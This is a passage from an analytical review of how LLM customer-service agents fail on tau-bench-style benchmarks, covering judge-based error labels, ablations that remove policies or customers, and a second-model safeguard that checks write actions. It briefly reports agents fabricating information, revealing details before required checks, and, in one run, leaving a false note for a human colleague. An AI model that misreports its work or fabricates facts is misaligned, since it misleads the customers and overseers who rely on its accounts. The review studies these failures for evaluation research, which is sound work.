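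Nguyen and colleagues conclude that agents are limited mainly by multi-step reasoning about policies and domains, and less by reading foreign-language tool descriptions. The claim about tool descriptions is well supported, but the claim about reasoning depends partly on how they group the tags. They count missed required actions under adherence to policy and procedure, although some missed actions break no rule. In Mei Patel's run from 2024, for example, the agent left the wrong address on one of two orders, which is a missed action but not a violation of the retail policy.

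For individual languages, the counts per 150 airline runs are easier to compare than the rates. Every row in this table except English comes from the fully translated setting.

| Language | Guideline violation | Missed required action | Incorrect interpretation | Argument error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 120 | 87 | 58 | 9 |
| Vietnamese | 126 | 92 | 91 | 8 |
| Thai | 158 | 102 | 106 | 8 |
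| Indonesian | 133 | 121 | 68 | 15 |
| Chinese | 129 | 113 | 79 | 10 |
| Filipino | 138 | 133 | 88 | 8 |

Incorrect interpretations increased most in Thai and Vietnamese, while missed actions increased most in Filipino and Indonesian. Results were even worse in Thai retail tasks, with 204 incorrect interpretations compared with 73 in English. Critical incorrect interpretations more than quadrupled, from 34 to 142, while guideline violations rose by only about a quarter.

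Poor translation may have caused some of these misreadings. Reviewers later approved 2,894 corrections to the translated material, but the experiments used the uncorrected version. However, native speakers found at most two serious problems per language in the samples they checked.

The published figures are also inconsistent. Nguyen and colleagues report a critical agent error rate of 38% for English, but their counts for the three domains add up to 367 of 834 runs, or 44%. For Thai with everything translated, they report 52%, but the rate calculated from the counts is 62%. The increase from English to Thai is similar either way. In telecom, the counts for conversations in Chinese are identical to the English ones in all six columns, which looks like a copying error.

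### Nearly 7,000 failures with emotional customers

τ-Emotion-Bench covers ten domains, including airline, retail, telecom, telehealth, restaurants and banking. Singh and colleagues reuse environments from τ-bench and two other projects, so their telecom domain is not the dual-control one that Barres and colleagues built. The customer has the same goal whatever the emotion, but can leave if the agent asks too many unnecessary questions or makes too little progress. If the customer leaves before the task is complete, it counts as a failure.

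The main breakdown covers 6,961 failed runs, pooled across eight models, in which the judge, Qwen3-235B, found at least one fault. The judge's prompt is adapted from the τ² review. Singh and colleagues sort its tags into 15 fault types and five categories.

| Category | Fault types | Share of faults across domains |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or extra action | Missed action, wrong order, extra action, repeated action | 25–36% |
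| Incomplete resolution | Misread intent, early stop | 20–29% |
| Wrong tool call | Wrong arguments, schema error | 14–27% |
| Integrity | Hallucination, inconsistency, information revealed early | Up to 24% |
| Policy and interaction | Policy breach, friction, emotional neglect, wrong transfer | 4–10% |

The most common individual type is misread intent at 15.9%, ahead of wrong order at 13.7%, wrong arguments at 12.9% and missed actions at 12.2%. The category name "incomplete resolution" is misleading because much of the category consists of misunderstood requests and tool results, which the τ² review would tag as incorrect interpretations. An agent can misunderstand a customer even when the customer has only one request.

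Emotional neglect, where the agent ignores a customer's need for reassurance, accounts for less than 1.7% of faults. The agents mostly failed emotional customers in the same ways they fail calm ones. Singh and colleagues also found that empathetic replies tended to come with more follow-up questions and did not consistently raise success. The figure for neglect may be low partly because a judge can identify a missing tool call more easily than missing reassurance.

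Missing or extra actions are the largest category in eight of the ten domains, reaching 35 to 36% in telehealth, travel, restaurants and telecom. In travel and restaurants, about half of these are actions in the wrong order. Incomplete resolution is the largest category only in airline, at 29.1%, and misread intent alone accounts for 18.9%. In banking, the largest category is wrong tool calls, at 27.0% (17.2% wrong arguments and 9.8% schema errors). Telecom agents often reveal information before completing the required checks (11.9%), and basketball agents often make things up (10.7%).

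These shares mainly describe how weak agents fail, because six of the eight models have 8 billion parameters or fewer and small models fail more often. Based on the published success rates, there were roughly 9,600 failures in total, and the two large models, Qwen3-235B (thinking version) and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, produced only about a fifth of them.

By the same estimate, the breakdown omits about 2,600 failed runs. Either the judge found no fault in them or the analysis excluded them for another reason. If they include many subtle failures, the breakdown overstates the share of errors that are easy to recognise.

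### Why policy violations look rare

The τ² judge tagged about a third of GPT-5-mini's errors as guideline violations, while the whole policy and interaction category in τ-Emotion-Bench makes up 4 to 10% of faults. The gap has no single explanation because the agents, tasks and judges all differ, and τ-Emotion-Bench's labels also spread broken rules across several categories.

Many rules in a domain policy require the agent to take a step, such as verifying the customer's identity, reminding them to list every item, or getting a "yes" before a refund. An agent that skips the step breaks the rule, but a judge with a "missed action" label can file the failure there. If the agent asks for confirmation after the refund, the judge can label the violation "wrong order". In telecom, revealing information before the required checks falls under integrity. Counting these faults as policy failures instead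 would raise telecom's policy share to between 16% and 22%.

The same agent errors can produce different policy-violation rates, depending on which labels a judge has and how many it may give each error. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, 30 of which break a rule, and 18 of those 30 are steps it left out. A judge without a "missed action" label reports 30% policy violations. If the judge has that label, may give only one label per error, and uses "missed action" whenever it applies, the figure falls to 12%. If it gives both labels to those 18 errors, policy violations make up 30 of 118 labels, or 25%.

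Both the τ² review and τ-Emotion-Bench allow several labels per error, so a missed reminder can count as both a missed action and a policy violation if the judge adds a second label. The τ² list also has a separate tag for missed actions, yet guideline violations are still its largest group in English. A separate category for missed actions therefore does not necessarily reduce the share of policy violations to single figures.

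Singh and colleagues' results show how much the unit of counting matters. In another analysis, they measured adherence to policy, particularly whether agents took actions that were unnecessary or that the customer had not confirmed. For some combinations of domain and emotion, the violation rate reached about 67% in telehealth and 91% in telecom, even among the stronger models. Rates this high are possible even if policy breaches are a small share of all faults. For example, if every failed run contains ten faults and one of them is a policy breach, every failed run breaks the policy, but breaches make up only 10% of faults.

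### Which errors decline in stronger models

Singh and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on successful runs, which lets us compare weaker and stronger agents under the same judge. They report the share of failed runs with at least one critical agent error in each category. After training on all ten domains, the 8-billion-parameter model's share fell from 38.4% to 20.0% for wrong tool calls and from 52.6% to 31.0% for incomplete resolution. Its share in every other category fell by at least 3 points.

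The number of failed runs with a critical wrong tool call fell by a calculated 57%, from about 490 to 210, but the total number of failures fell by only 18%, from 1,284 to 1,052. Many of the original runs must have contained more than one serious problem, so they still failed after one was removed. Eliminating a category of error that appears in 38% of failures would therefore not prevent 38% of failures.

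Integrity errors seem to depend more on the size of the model than on this training. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, training reduced them from 33.9% to 31.5% of failed runs. The trained 8-billion-parameter model had them in 12.4% of its failed runs, close to the 10.2% for Qwen3-235B. The gap was wider for missing or extra actions, at 32.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 26.5% for Qwen3-235B.

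DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the lowest share in nearly every category, so one kind of error did not replace another. Each of its failures may contain fewer mistakes, because a competent agent goes wrong once and handles the rest of the conversation properly. Or more of its failures may have causes that the judge does not classify as critical agent errors, such as an ambiguous instruction.

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a different list of error categories to four larger models. It ran seven benchmarks, including τ-bench and τ²-bench, with the same agent software and used a language model to help classify the failures. Its combined results across domains therefore include web searches and games as well as customer service.

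"Reasoning deficit" was the largest category for three of the models, accounting for 71.6% of Qwen3-235B's failures, 52.1% of Gemini-3-Flash's and 49.2% of GPT-5-mini's. DeepSeek-V3.2's largest category was parsing failures (37.8%), in which the software could not read the model's output as a valid action, followed by reasoning deficits (31.8%). GPT-5-mini also ran out of steps in 32.4% of its failures, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 24.5%.

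None of Zhu and colleagues' six categories covers policy violations, so a missed airline rule would probably count as a reasoning deficit, as would a misread price or a forgotten request. The categories are better at separating technical failures from other kinds, but even technical failures depend on the set-up. Zhu and colleagues describe a limit of 20 steps. In the τ² airline and retail domains, GPT-5-mini averaged about 20 steps and Gemini-3-Flash averaged 9 to 11, so a higher limit would presumably have changed the breakdown of GPT-5-mini's failures more than Gemini's. However, some of the averages exceed 20, so the limit cannot have applied in the same way everywhere.

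The shared software also caused failures. DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate in τ² retail was 81.1% in the original set-up and 45.6% in Zhu and colleagues' version, so its failure rate nearly tripled. In the retail domain of the original τ-bench, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 61.2% to 28.7%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. After reading some of the trajectories, Zhu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or did not match the expected format. An error breakdown from this set-up therefore describes a model combined with its software. The four models also cannot be ranked simply from weak to strong, since DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 85.1% of telecom tasks and Gemini-3-Flash only 35.1%, but Gemini did better in airline.

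*TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, covers a wider range of models: GPT-5.4 Mini, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2.5, Llama-3.3-70B and three small Qwen3 models. It analyses around 10,000 trajectories from τ²-bench, BFCL v4, ALFWorld and ACEBench. It divides failures into action–plan, monitoring and outcome evaluation failures, then links each type to an ability the agent lacked, such as tracking the state of the task, correcting itself or following policy.

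Labelling the failure separately from the missing ability avoids one problem with a flat list, where a judge has to choose between the missed rule and the faulty action. In Yusuf's run, the premature exchange could be an action–plan failure, linked to poor policy adherence because the agent skipped the reminder. The false note to the human colleague could be a monitoring failure, linked to poor state tracking. A judge still has to infer the missing ability from behaviour, and an agent may skip a reminder because it overlooked the rule or because it assumed the customer had finished.

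Roy Chowdhury and colleagues find that some failure patterns recur across benchmarks and model families. This is consistent with the differences in Zhu and colleagues' results, since all models can have the same kinds of failure in different proportions.

### How reliable the labels are

Comparing two judges' results on similar material is one way to test them. Qwen3-235B played the customer in both SEATauBench and the main τ-Emotion-Bench runs, but the judges found very different rates of customer error. In SEATauBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found critical customer errors in 184 of the 834 English runs, or 22%. In τ-Emotion-Bench, the judge flagged 449 customer turns in 6,961 failed runs as possible hallucinations, and a second check by a model judge confirmed only 124. Even if each confirmed turn came from a different run, less than 2% of the failed runs would be affected.

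The definitions explain part of this gap, because the 22% includes errors that helped the agent and errors other than hallucinations. The tasks also differ. But the second check alone removed 72% of the flagged turns, so either the first check flagged many turns that had no error or the second dismissed many real errors. In τ-Emotion-Bench, the main judge was also the same model as the simulated customer, which may make it less likely to detect that customer's mistakes.

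Singh and colleagues also repeated their tests with a different model, GLM-5.2, as the customer. The failure rate fell from 44.1% to 22.5% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent, and from 48.1% to 21.4% with GLM-5.3 as the agent. About half of these failures therefore depended on which model played the customer, yet the judge attributed hardly any to the customer. These findings can both be true if the first customer was harder to serve, for instance because it gave information less readily, but a better agent would have coped. The label "agent error" therefore cannot mean that the agent would have failed with every reasonable customer.

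The reference actions can also mislead a judge. They help it detect omissions, such as a second item that the agent should have exchanged, but they show only one way to complete the task. The successful runs that Singh and colleagues collected for training averaged 9.5 tool calls, compared with 5.2 actions in the matching references. A judge that compares the two lists too literally could label the additional calls, about four per run, as extra actions. Across the ten domains, between 34% and 57% of the connected pairs of tools can validly run in either order, so some of the 13.7% of faults labelled "wrong order" may be harmless.

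A judge may label a technical error even when it has no effect on the customer. Suppose an airline agent calls a tool named "think", which does not exist. The call changes nothing in the database and breaks no airline rule, but it fits the τ² definition of a schema error. A judge that uses severity levels well would call it minor, but one that has to choose a single fault for a failed run might pick it because it is easy to identify, and miss a misread fare rule several turns later.

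Agreement with human annotators is a more direct test. GPT-5 chose the same category as Barke and colleagues' annotators in fewer than half of the retail runs, even with extra help. That task was harder in one respect, because only the decisive error counted. A judge that may list every error has more chances to include the one a person would choose, but also more chances to inflate the totals with errors a person would dismiss.

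Neither of the two large customer-service studies had people check the judge's labels. Singh and colleagues had a person complete some of the tasks that the agents kept failing, which confirms that those tasks are solvable, and Nguyen and colleagues had native speakers review translations. To test the labels, annotators would need to label a random sample of the judged runs without seeing the judge's answers. About 400 runs would be enough to estimate the rate of agreement to within 5 percentage points. At 20 minutes per run, this would take one person less than four weeks.

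## Experiments that isolate the cause of failure

Human annotators and model judges infer the cause of a failure from the run itself. An experiment can test a suspected cause more directly. Researchers change one condition, such as whether the agent has the domain policy, rerun the same tasks and compare the success rates, without having to classify each failure as a "wrong argument" or a "wrong decision".

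These experiments don't measure each cause's share of failures, because a failure can have more than one cause. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 tasks. It fails 15 only because the customer is hard to guide, 20 only because it cannot work out the repair, and 25 for both reasons. Removing the customer lets the agent complete 15 more tasks, and supplying the repair lets it complete 20 more. The other 25 fail in both experiments, so the two effects add up to 35 rather than 60. A change can also affect more than the researchers intended. For example, removing the customer also removes the customer's own mistakes.

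### Taking away the policy

Yao and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2024. They removed the domain policy from the prompts of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, kept the tools, and measured success at pass^1.

| Model | Domain | With policy | Without policy | Fall in points | Fall relative to the original rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Retail | 61.2% | 56.8% | 4.4 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | Airline | 33.2% | 10.8% | 22.4 | 67% |
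| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Retail | 20.0% | 14.5% | 5.5 | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Airline | 10.8% | 9.6% | 1.2 | 11% |

The airline policy contains rules that no model could guess, such as how many free bags a silver member gets in economy. Without these rules, GPT-4o lost two-thirds of its airline successes and solved 10.8% of the tasks, while GPT-3.5 solved 9.6%. Nearly all of GPT-4o's lead in airline therefore came from its use of the policy. GPT-4o failed most airline tasks even with the policy, but it did not simply ignore the rules.

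The retail falls were much smaller. Yao and colleagues conclude that the retail rules are close to common sense and that the agents may not be making full use of the policy. The design of the tools is another possible explanation. The retail exchange tool rejects any order that is not "delivered", and it returns an error if the number of new items doesn't match the number of old ones. An agent without the policy can learn these rules from the error messages, or guess them from the tool's name, which includes the words "exchange delivered order items". The airline booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. So when the experiment removed the written policy from both domains, the retail tools still enforced more of the rules than the airline tools did.

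The reward also doesn't depend on rules such as getting an explicit "yes" before a return, so an agent that stops asking for confirmation when the policy is removed gets the same reward. The 4.4-point difference therefore reflects only the rules that affect the final database or the required information.

GPT-3.5's small drop on the airline tasks is harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues take it as a sign that the model could not process complex airline rules. But the model solved only 10.8% of tasks to begin with, so its score could not fall far, and the few tasks it solved may have required no special rule.

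With 115 retail tasks, the standard error on each of GPT-4o's success rates could be as high as 4.6 points, so the 4.4-point fall in retail may be due to chance. The 22.4-point fall in the airline domain is difficult to explain by chance, even with only 50 tasks.

These results don't show why GPT-4o failed two-thirds of the airline tasks when it had the policy. An agent can apply the baggage rules in one task and miss a cancellation rule in the next. The experiment measures how much the policy contributed to the successes, while the 25% share of wrong decisions in the 2024 breakdown describes the failures. The two numbers are compatible, but neither can be derived from the other.

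The averages from 2024 combine tasks where the agent must refuse a request with tasks where it must carry one out correctly. Separate results for each kind would narrow this down. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which tests a way of guiding agents through whole procedures, divides the τ²-bench tasks along these lines. Deleting the policy should lower scores most on the refusal tasks, because the agent would no longer have the instructions that tell it what to refuse.

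Nobody appears to have published a rerun with 2026 models. Its results would be harder to interpret than the original ones, because the policies have been public since 2024 and newer models may have seen them in training. An agent could then follow a rule even after it was removed from the prompt.

### Taking away the customer

Researchers can also remove the conversation. Liu and colleagues turned τ-bench into a single-turn test, in which the customer states every requirement at the start and the agent then works alone with its tools. Here, Yusuf Rossi would have named both the keyboard and the thermostat before the agent touched his order. Liu and colleagues made this change to isolate reasoning while testing a way to train policies into a model, not to measure how much the conversation lowers performance.

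Barres and colleagues compared three modes in the telecom domain of τ²-bench to isolate the cause of failure. They tested GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from April 2025.

| Mode | What the agent gets | Who operates the phone | Main difficulty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The policy and whatever the customer reports | The simulated customer | Finding the repair and guiding the customer |
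| No user | A ticket with the problem and the criteria for success | The agent | Finding the repair |
| Oracle plan | The full list of tool calls that solves the task | The simulated customer | Guiding the customer |

In default mode, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks and o4-mini 42%. When the models worked alone, their success rates were 18 and 25 points higher, at about 52% and 67%. With 114 tasks, each rate has a standard error of at most 5 points, so chance would not readily produce either increase. It could readily produce the 7-point difference between the two increases, so that difference is not good evidence that o4-mini is worse at guiding people.

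Barres and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and o4-mini with no customer to guide and every tool under the agent's control, and more than half of each model's failures remained. GPT-4.1's failure rate fell from about 66% to 48%, a reduction of roughly 27%, and o4-mini's fell from about 58% to 33%, a reduction of 43%. These results only partly support the paper's description of communication and coordination as critical bottlenecks "over pure reasoning capabilities".

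The 18- and 25-point gaps also have causes other than the difficulty of talking to someone. The ticket states what counts as success, which an agent in default mode has to work out from the conversation. An agent that operates the phone also sees the tool results directly, while in default mode it depends on what the customer reports. The simulated customer can also make mistakes. Annotators reviewed 50 telecom conversations between two copies of GPT-4.1 and found three (6%) in which a customer error prevented the agent from completing the task. The 95% interval for that rate is about 2% to 16%, so customer errors could account for a small or a substantial part of the gap.

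A fairer comparison would give the default agent the same ticket and let it guide the customer. The remaining difference would then come from the conversation and the customer's errors, rather than from one agent having better information.

### Giving the agent the answer

The oracle plan tests the opposite arrangement, in which the agent knows every step, including those the customer must take, and only has to make sure they are carried out. This raised success for both models, but more for o4-mini than for GPT-4.1. Barres and colleagues suggest that o4-mini was better at using the plan.

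Giving the agent the plan and giving it direct control of the phone each helped both models, so difficulty with reasoning and difficulty with guiding the customer each caused some of the failures. If reasoning were the only obstacle, an agent with the plan would solve nearly everything, and if guiding the customer were the only obstacle, the plan would make no difference. No mode combined a full plan with direct control of the phone, so it is unknown how many failures needed both changes. Such a mode would mostly test whether the agent can copy out a list of tool calls, but it would give an upper limit for comparing the other modes.

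Barres and colleagues also tested a version of the telecom policy that spelled out the workflow for each type of problem in more detail. The original policy was already closer to a repair manual than to a set of restrictions, because a language model had drafted it from the tasks and their solutions. The more detailed version raised success slightly in default mode and when the agent worked alone, but lowered it for both models when they also had the oracle plan. Barres and colleagues suspect that two sets of instructions confused the agents. The agent may, for instance, have started on diagnostic steps in the workflow that the plan made unnecessary, but the effect was small and this explanation is a guess.

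Sierra later used a similar design in banking, giving the agent the right documents. In telecom, the workflow policy helped only modestly, which suggests that the 2025 models already had adequate written instructions but failed to carry them out over a long conversation.

### More steps, fewer successes

Telecom tasks are designed to require different numbers of repairs, so Barres and colleagues could compare success on short and long tasks. In default mode, both models fell to almost zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. They did better when working alone, by 30 to 40 points on shorter tasks but by less than 20 points on longer ones.

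That shrinking gap does not necessarily mean that guiding a customer matters less in long tasks, because a success rate that is already near zero cannot fall much further. If default success is close to 0% and the gap is less than 20 points, the agent must also be failing more than 80% of the long tasks when it works alone. Barres and colleagues therefore conclude that communication is not the only obstacle in long tasks.

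Accumulated errors could produce a decline like this, since an agent that completes seven of eight repairs still scores 0. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish 43% of eight-step tasks. To finish only 6%, it would have to get each step right about 70% of the time. Either the 2025 agents were quite unreliable at individual steps, or the steps in long tasks were harder than those in short ones.

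There is some reason to suspect the latter. The tasks cover three kinds of problem, and their lengths differ:

| Problem | Tasks | Average actions needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service | 29 | 2.3 | 1–8 |
| Mobile data not working | 36 | 4.3 | 2–8 |
| Picture messages not sending | 49 | 6.0 | 2–12 |

Every task that needs more than eight actions is about picture messages. These tasks are also more intricate, because the agent may have to restore the phone's service before it can deal with the messages. Length and problem type therefore change together, so the decline cannot be attributed to length alone. A cleaner test would add independent repairs to a single kind of problem.

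The same caution applies to the comparison of customer personas. Agents generally did better with a customer who was comfortable with phones than with a retired librarian who found technology overwhelming. However, they did as badly with customers who had no persona as they did with the librarian, or worse. Barres and colleagues randomly assigned one persona to each task instead of running every task with every persona, so each group contains different tasks, probably fewer than 40, and some of the difference in performance may come from the tasks.

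### What the telecom results mean for newer models

As with the policy experiment, nobody seems to have published a rerun of the three modes with 2026 models, but overall scores limit what a rerun could show. In Artificial Analysis' independently measured *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, two models score 99.1% in the default set-up, equivalent to failing one task in 114. Removing the customer could therefore raise their scores by at most 0.9 points. These models must also succeed on nearly all of the tasks with more than seven actions.

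The 2025 figures no longer describe leading agents, but they are still cited. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, cites the drop of 18 to 25 points as the finding from telecom. In their lay summary for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Barres and colleagues write that the best assistants succeed on 34 to 49% of the new tasks.

High telecom scores do not show that agents can now follow difficult rules. *PolicyBank* (2026), which studies how agents can improve their understanding of a policy, left telecom out because pass rates had reached about 98% and because the domain depends much less on policy than airline and retail do. An agent that scores well on telecom can follow a repair procedure and guide a cooperative customer through it, but it has had less need to refuse requests.

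### A regression on departures from the reference

*SABER* approaches the question from existing runs. Cuadron and colleagues, a team at Amazon, took τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the open-weight model Qwen3-Thinking-235B. For each run, they counted the write actions and compared the total with the number in the reference solution. They did the same for all other actions, which are mainly lookups. Then they fitted a logistic regression, which in this case has the form:

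ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (difference in write actions) + c × (difference in other actions)

Here p is the chance of success and p / (1 − p) is the odds, so a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. Each additional difference in write actions multiplies the odds by e^b. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, b is −3.32, so the multiplier is about 0.04. One missing or extra write action would lower a 75% chance of success to about 11% (odds of 0.12 to 1). One missing or extra lookup multiplies the odds by 0.81, which would lower the same 75% chance to 71%.

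| Model | Domain | Cut in odds per write action | Cut in odds per other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 65% | 1% (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 55% | 2% (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 92% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 87% | 4% (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 91% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 96% | 19% |

The cuts for write actions range from 55% to 92% in retail and from 87% to 96% in airline. The paper's introduction swaps these two ranges, as the paper's coefficients show. The introduction also puts every cut for lookups below 10%, but two of the six are higher.

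A single lookup has little effect, but lookups are far more common than write actions, which make up only 14 to 18% of all steps. In Claude's airline runs, each lookup that differs from the reference multiplies the estimated odds of success by 0.81, so ten cut them by 88%, nearly as much as one write action. For GPT-5 in retail, ten would cut the odds by only about 10%. Long detours therefore seem to be a bad sign for some agents but not others. They may also result from confusion, since confused agents tend to look more things up.

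### How much the grading explains

The estimated cuts in odds are below 100% because some runs with the wrong number of write actions still pass the database check. If all of them failed, the regression would only restate the grading rule. The count includes calls that the tool rejects, which leave the database unchanged. Some tasks also have several correct solutions. In one airline task that Cuadron and colleagues corrected, the agent can correctly change the flights in either one call or two.

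A more serious limitation is that the regression compares only the number of write actions, not their content. In Sofia Kim's run, the agent recorded one paid bag when it should have recorded none. It made the right number of calls, so the difference in write actions is zero, the same as for a perfect run. In Mei Patel's run, the agent corrected one address too few, which counts as a difference of one. The measure therefore detects many partial resolutions and superfluous actions, but misses wrong arguments, the largest category in the 2024 retail breakdown. It also misses some wrong decisions, such as returning an item instead of exchanging it, because each counts as one write action.

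This may help explain why the cuts are smaller in retail for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Thinking. If more retail failures have the right number of calls but a wrong value in one of them, many failed runs will have a difference of zero, and the count will predict success less well. Cuadron and colleagues did not test this explanation.

*SABER* also defines a "decisive deviation" as the first point where a failed run departs from a successful one. Under this definition, a harmless extra lookup at the start of a conversation would be decisive even if the agent's only real mistake was a refund ten turns later. The regression does not use this definition. It compares totals for the whole run, regardless of the order of events, so it cannot identify the step that made a run fail.

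The regression shows that failed runs often contain too many or too few write actions, but not whether checks on write actions would prevent failures. Testing that requires adding the checks and running the tasks again.

### Checking write actions before they happen

Cuadron and colleagues did this with a safeguard that they also call SABER. A second model watches the agent and steps in before any write action, but lets lookups go ahead without a check. The model translates the tool call into plain language and asks the simulated customer to confirm it. It also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and tool requirements just before the action. It summarises older parts of the conversation and passes on only those relevant to the customer's latest message.

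They tested three models on the original tasks and on a corrected set, averaging three runs with a limit of 30 turns.

| Tasks | Qwen3-Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, original | 49.3 → 63.3% | 45.3 → 62.6% | 51.3 → 56.0% |
| Retail, original | 64.3 → 71.6% | 77.1 → 76.5% | 73.3 → 78.3% |
| Airline, corrected | 58.5 → 78.2% | 78.9 → 82.0% | 72.1 → 80.3% |
| Retail, corrected | 66.9 → 77.7% | 81.4 → 83.0% | 82.3 → 81.0% |

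Success rose in ten of the twelve comparisons and fell slightly in two, both in retail. For GPT-5 on the original retail tasks, the paper reports a gain of 3.1 points in its text but a fall of 0.6 in its results table. With so few tasks, changes of a few points mean little. The gains for Qwen3-Thinking are the most convincing, because they are large and appear in all four sets.

In the airline domain, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score by 17.3 points on the original tasks but only 3.1 on the corrected ones. Correcting the tasks raised the score by 33.6 points without any safeguard, so many of GPT-5's original failures had more to do with the tasks than with unchecked write actions. On faulty or vague tasks, the safeguard may have helped because the extra confirmation gave the customer another chance to mention a preference that the instruction left unclear.

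Cuadron and colleagues also tested parts of the safeguard separately, with Qwen3-Thinking on the corrected tasks:

| Tasks | No safeguard | Reminder of the rules | Confirmation by the customer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 58.0% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.7% |
| Retail | 66.9% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 77.7% |

The reminder is almost the reverse of the 2024 policy experiment. Qwen3-Thinking already had the rules in its prompt, yet repeating the important ones at the right moment coincided with gains of 10 points in airline and 14 in retail. This is some of the best evidence that agents fail to apply rules they have been given, at least for this model. However, the versions with a safeguard also summarised the older conversation, and no version tested the summaries alone, so part of the gain may come from a shorter, tidier context rather than the reminder.

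Confirmation should help with different errors. A customer can object when the agent says it is about to exchange a lamp for the wrong model, but does not know the baggage rules. In the airline domain, the gain from using both checks was almost exactly the sum of their separate gains, as it would be if each prevented different failures. In retail, either check alone did slightly better than both together. The two may have prevented many of the same failures there, or the extra turns may have used up some of the 30-turn limit. The difference of about 3 points could also be chance.

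The retail policy already requires such a confirmation, so the safeguard partly enforces an existing rule, using a second model to ensure that the question is asked and matches the tool call. The gain on the corrected airline tasks depended heavily on which second model was used. It was about 10 points with another copy of Qwen3-Thinking and 19.7 points with Qwen3-Instruct, a version of the model tuned to follow instructions. This difference makes it hard to say how many failures checks in general could prevent.

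Other reviewers have had mixed results. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), a separate model comments on an agent's tool calls before they run. In its breakdown of τ²-bench failures, policy violations drop from 31% to 18%. Such a reviewer can, for example, enforce the rule that the agent must check for available seats before it books a flight. But the reviewer also sometimes objected to acceptable responses. Instructions written for τ²-bench did not solve this. Average success was 52.9% with them and 55.8% with the general instructions. Because a reviewer can also introduce errors, the net change in success may understate how many bad actions it stopped.

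None of these experiments tests whether checking write actions works better than checking other steps. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) comes closer. In its system, a weaker model works ahead, and a stronger model reviews any write action before it takes effect. On τ²-bench, when the stronger model also had to review replies before they reached the customer, calls to it more than tripled, but the quality of the results did not improve.

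This fits the idea that checks on write actions are the most efficient, though the benchmark's grading again favours that outcome. If an agent quotes a customer the wrong price and the customer then asks for the wrong exchange, a reviewer can still stop the exchange. If the customer leaves misinformed without asking for anything, the database is unchanged and the run may pass, but a business would probably still want to catch the error.

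## Failures in the banking and voice versions

In the retail and airline domains, the agent has the whole policy in its prompt and reads the customer's name as typed text. In the 2026 versions, a banking agent must first find the rules, and a voice agent must hear the customer correctly. Agents still make many of the errors known from the older domains, but some runs now fail before those errors can occur.

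### Rules and tools that the agent has to find

In one banking task from Sierra, a customer wants to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. The agent starts with 14 tools and general instructions that do not explain how to close a card. It has to search 698 documents for the procedure, which requires it to check the age of the account and look for open disputes, replacement cards on order and any unpaid balance.

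Yuki owes $75, so the agent must first arrange payment from a checking account, then check whether Yuki tried to close the card within the past year, and record the reason for closing it now. Because Yuki has held the card for three years, the agent should then offer to waive the fee for a year. Yuki will accept this offer but has instructions not to ask for it. An agent that closes the card as requested fails the task.

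The reference solution uses seven of the 51 tools that appear only in the documents. Their names end in arbitrary digits, as in "freeze_debit_card_3892", so the agent can't practically guess them. The agent must also unlock each tool before using it. According to its instructions, unlocking a tool without using it "causes issues in database logging", so the agent may lose the reward even for harmless exploration.

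Models can rarely solve these tasks by common sense alone. Without the documents, the four models Sierra tested solved between 0.8% and 2.3% of the tasks, and two of the 97 tasks only check that the agent does not invent missing information. By contrast, GPT-4o solved 56.8% of retail tasks without the policy in the 2024 experiment. GPT-5.2 solved 11.9% of tasks when all the documents were in the prompt, as the policies are in the older domains, and 25.5% when it searched for what it needed.

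### How many failures come from the search

Sierra also gave agents exactly the documents each task requires. The table compares this with having agents search the files using terminal commands, the best search method for all five models. The last column is calculated from the success rates.

| Model | Agent searches | Documents supplied | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 32.7% | 10% |
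| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4% | 33.8% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.3% | 21% |

About four-fifths or more of each model's failures remained when it was given the documents instead of having to search for them. Unlike the solution plan in the telecom experiment, these documents do not list the steps for each customer, so the agent still has to work out which rules apply and follow them in a live conversation.

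As in the telecom experiments, the reductions reflect more than one cause. Supplying 19 relevant documents also shows the agent which rules matter and removes hundreds of distracting pages.

Agents that found more of the required documents did not always solve more tasks. With one of the embedding-based search tools, which look for passages of similar meaning, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the required documents and solved 18.3% of tasks, while GPT-5.2 found 43% and solved 23.5%. Sierra later found that GPT-5.5 solved more tasks than GPT-5.2 with about half as many searches per task (9.1 compared with 19.4). GPT-5.5's searches were more specific, and it searched again when the customer brought up something new, such as a medical emergency.

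Scores have risen considerably since March. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page lists independent runs in which Qwen3.8 Max scored highest at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. These agents had to find the relevant documents themselves, yet they scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 did when it was given them. Some of the rise may come from the revised tasks or from different search tools.

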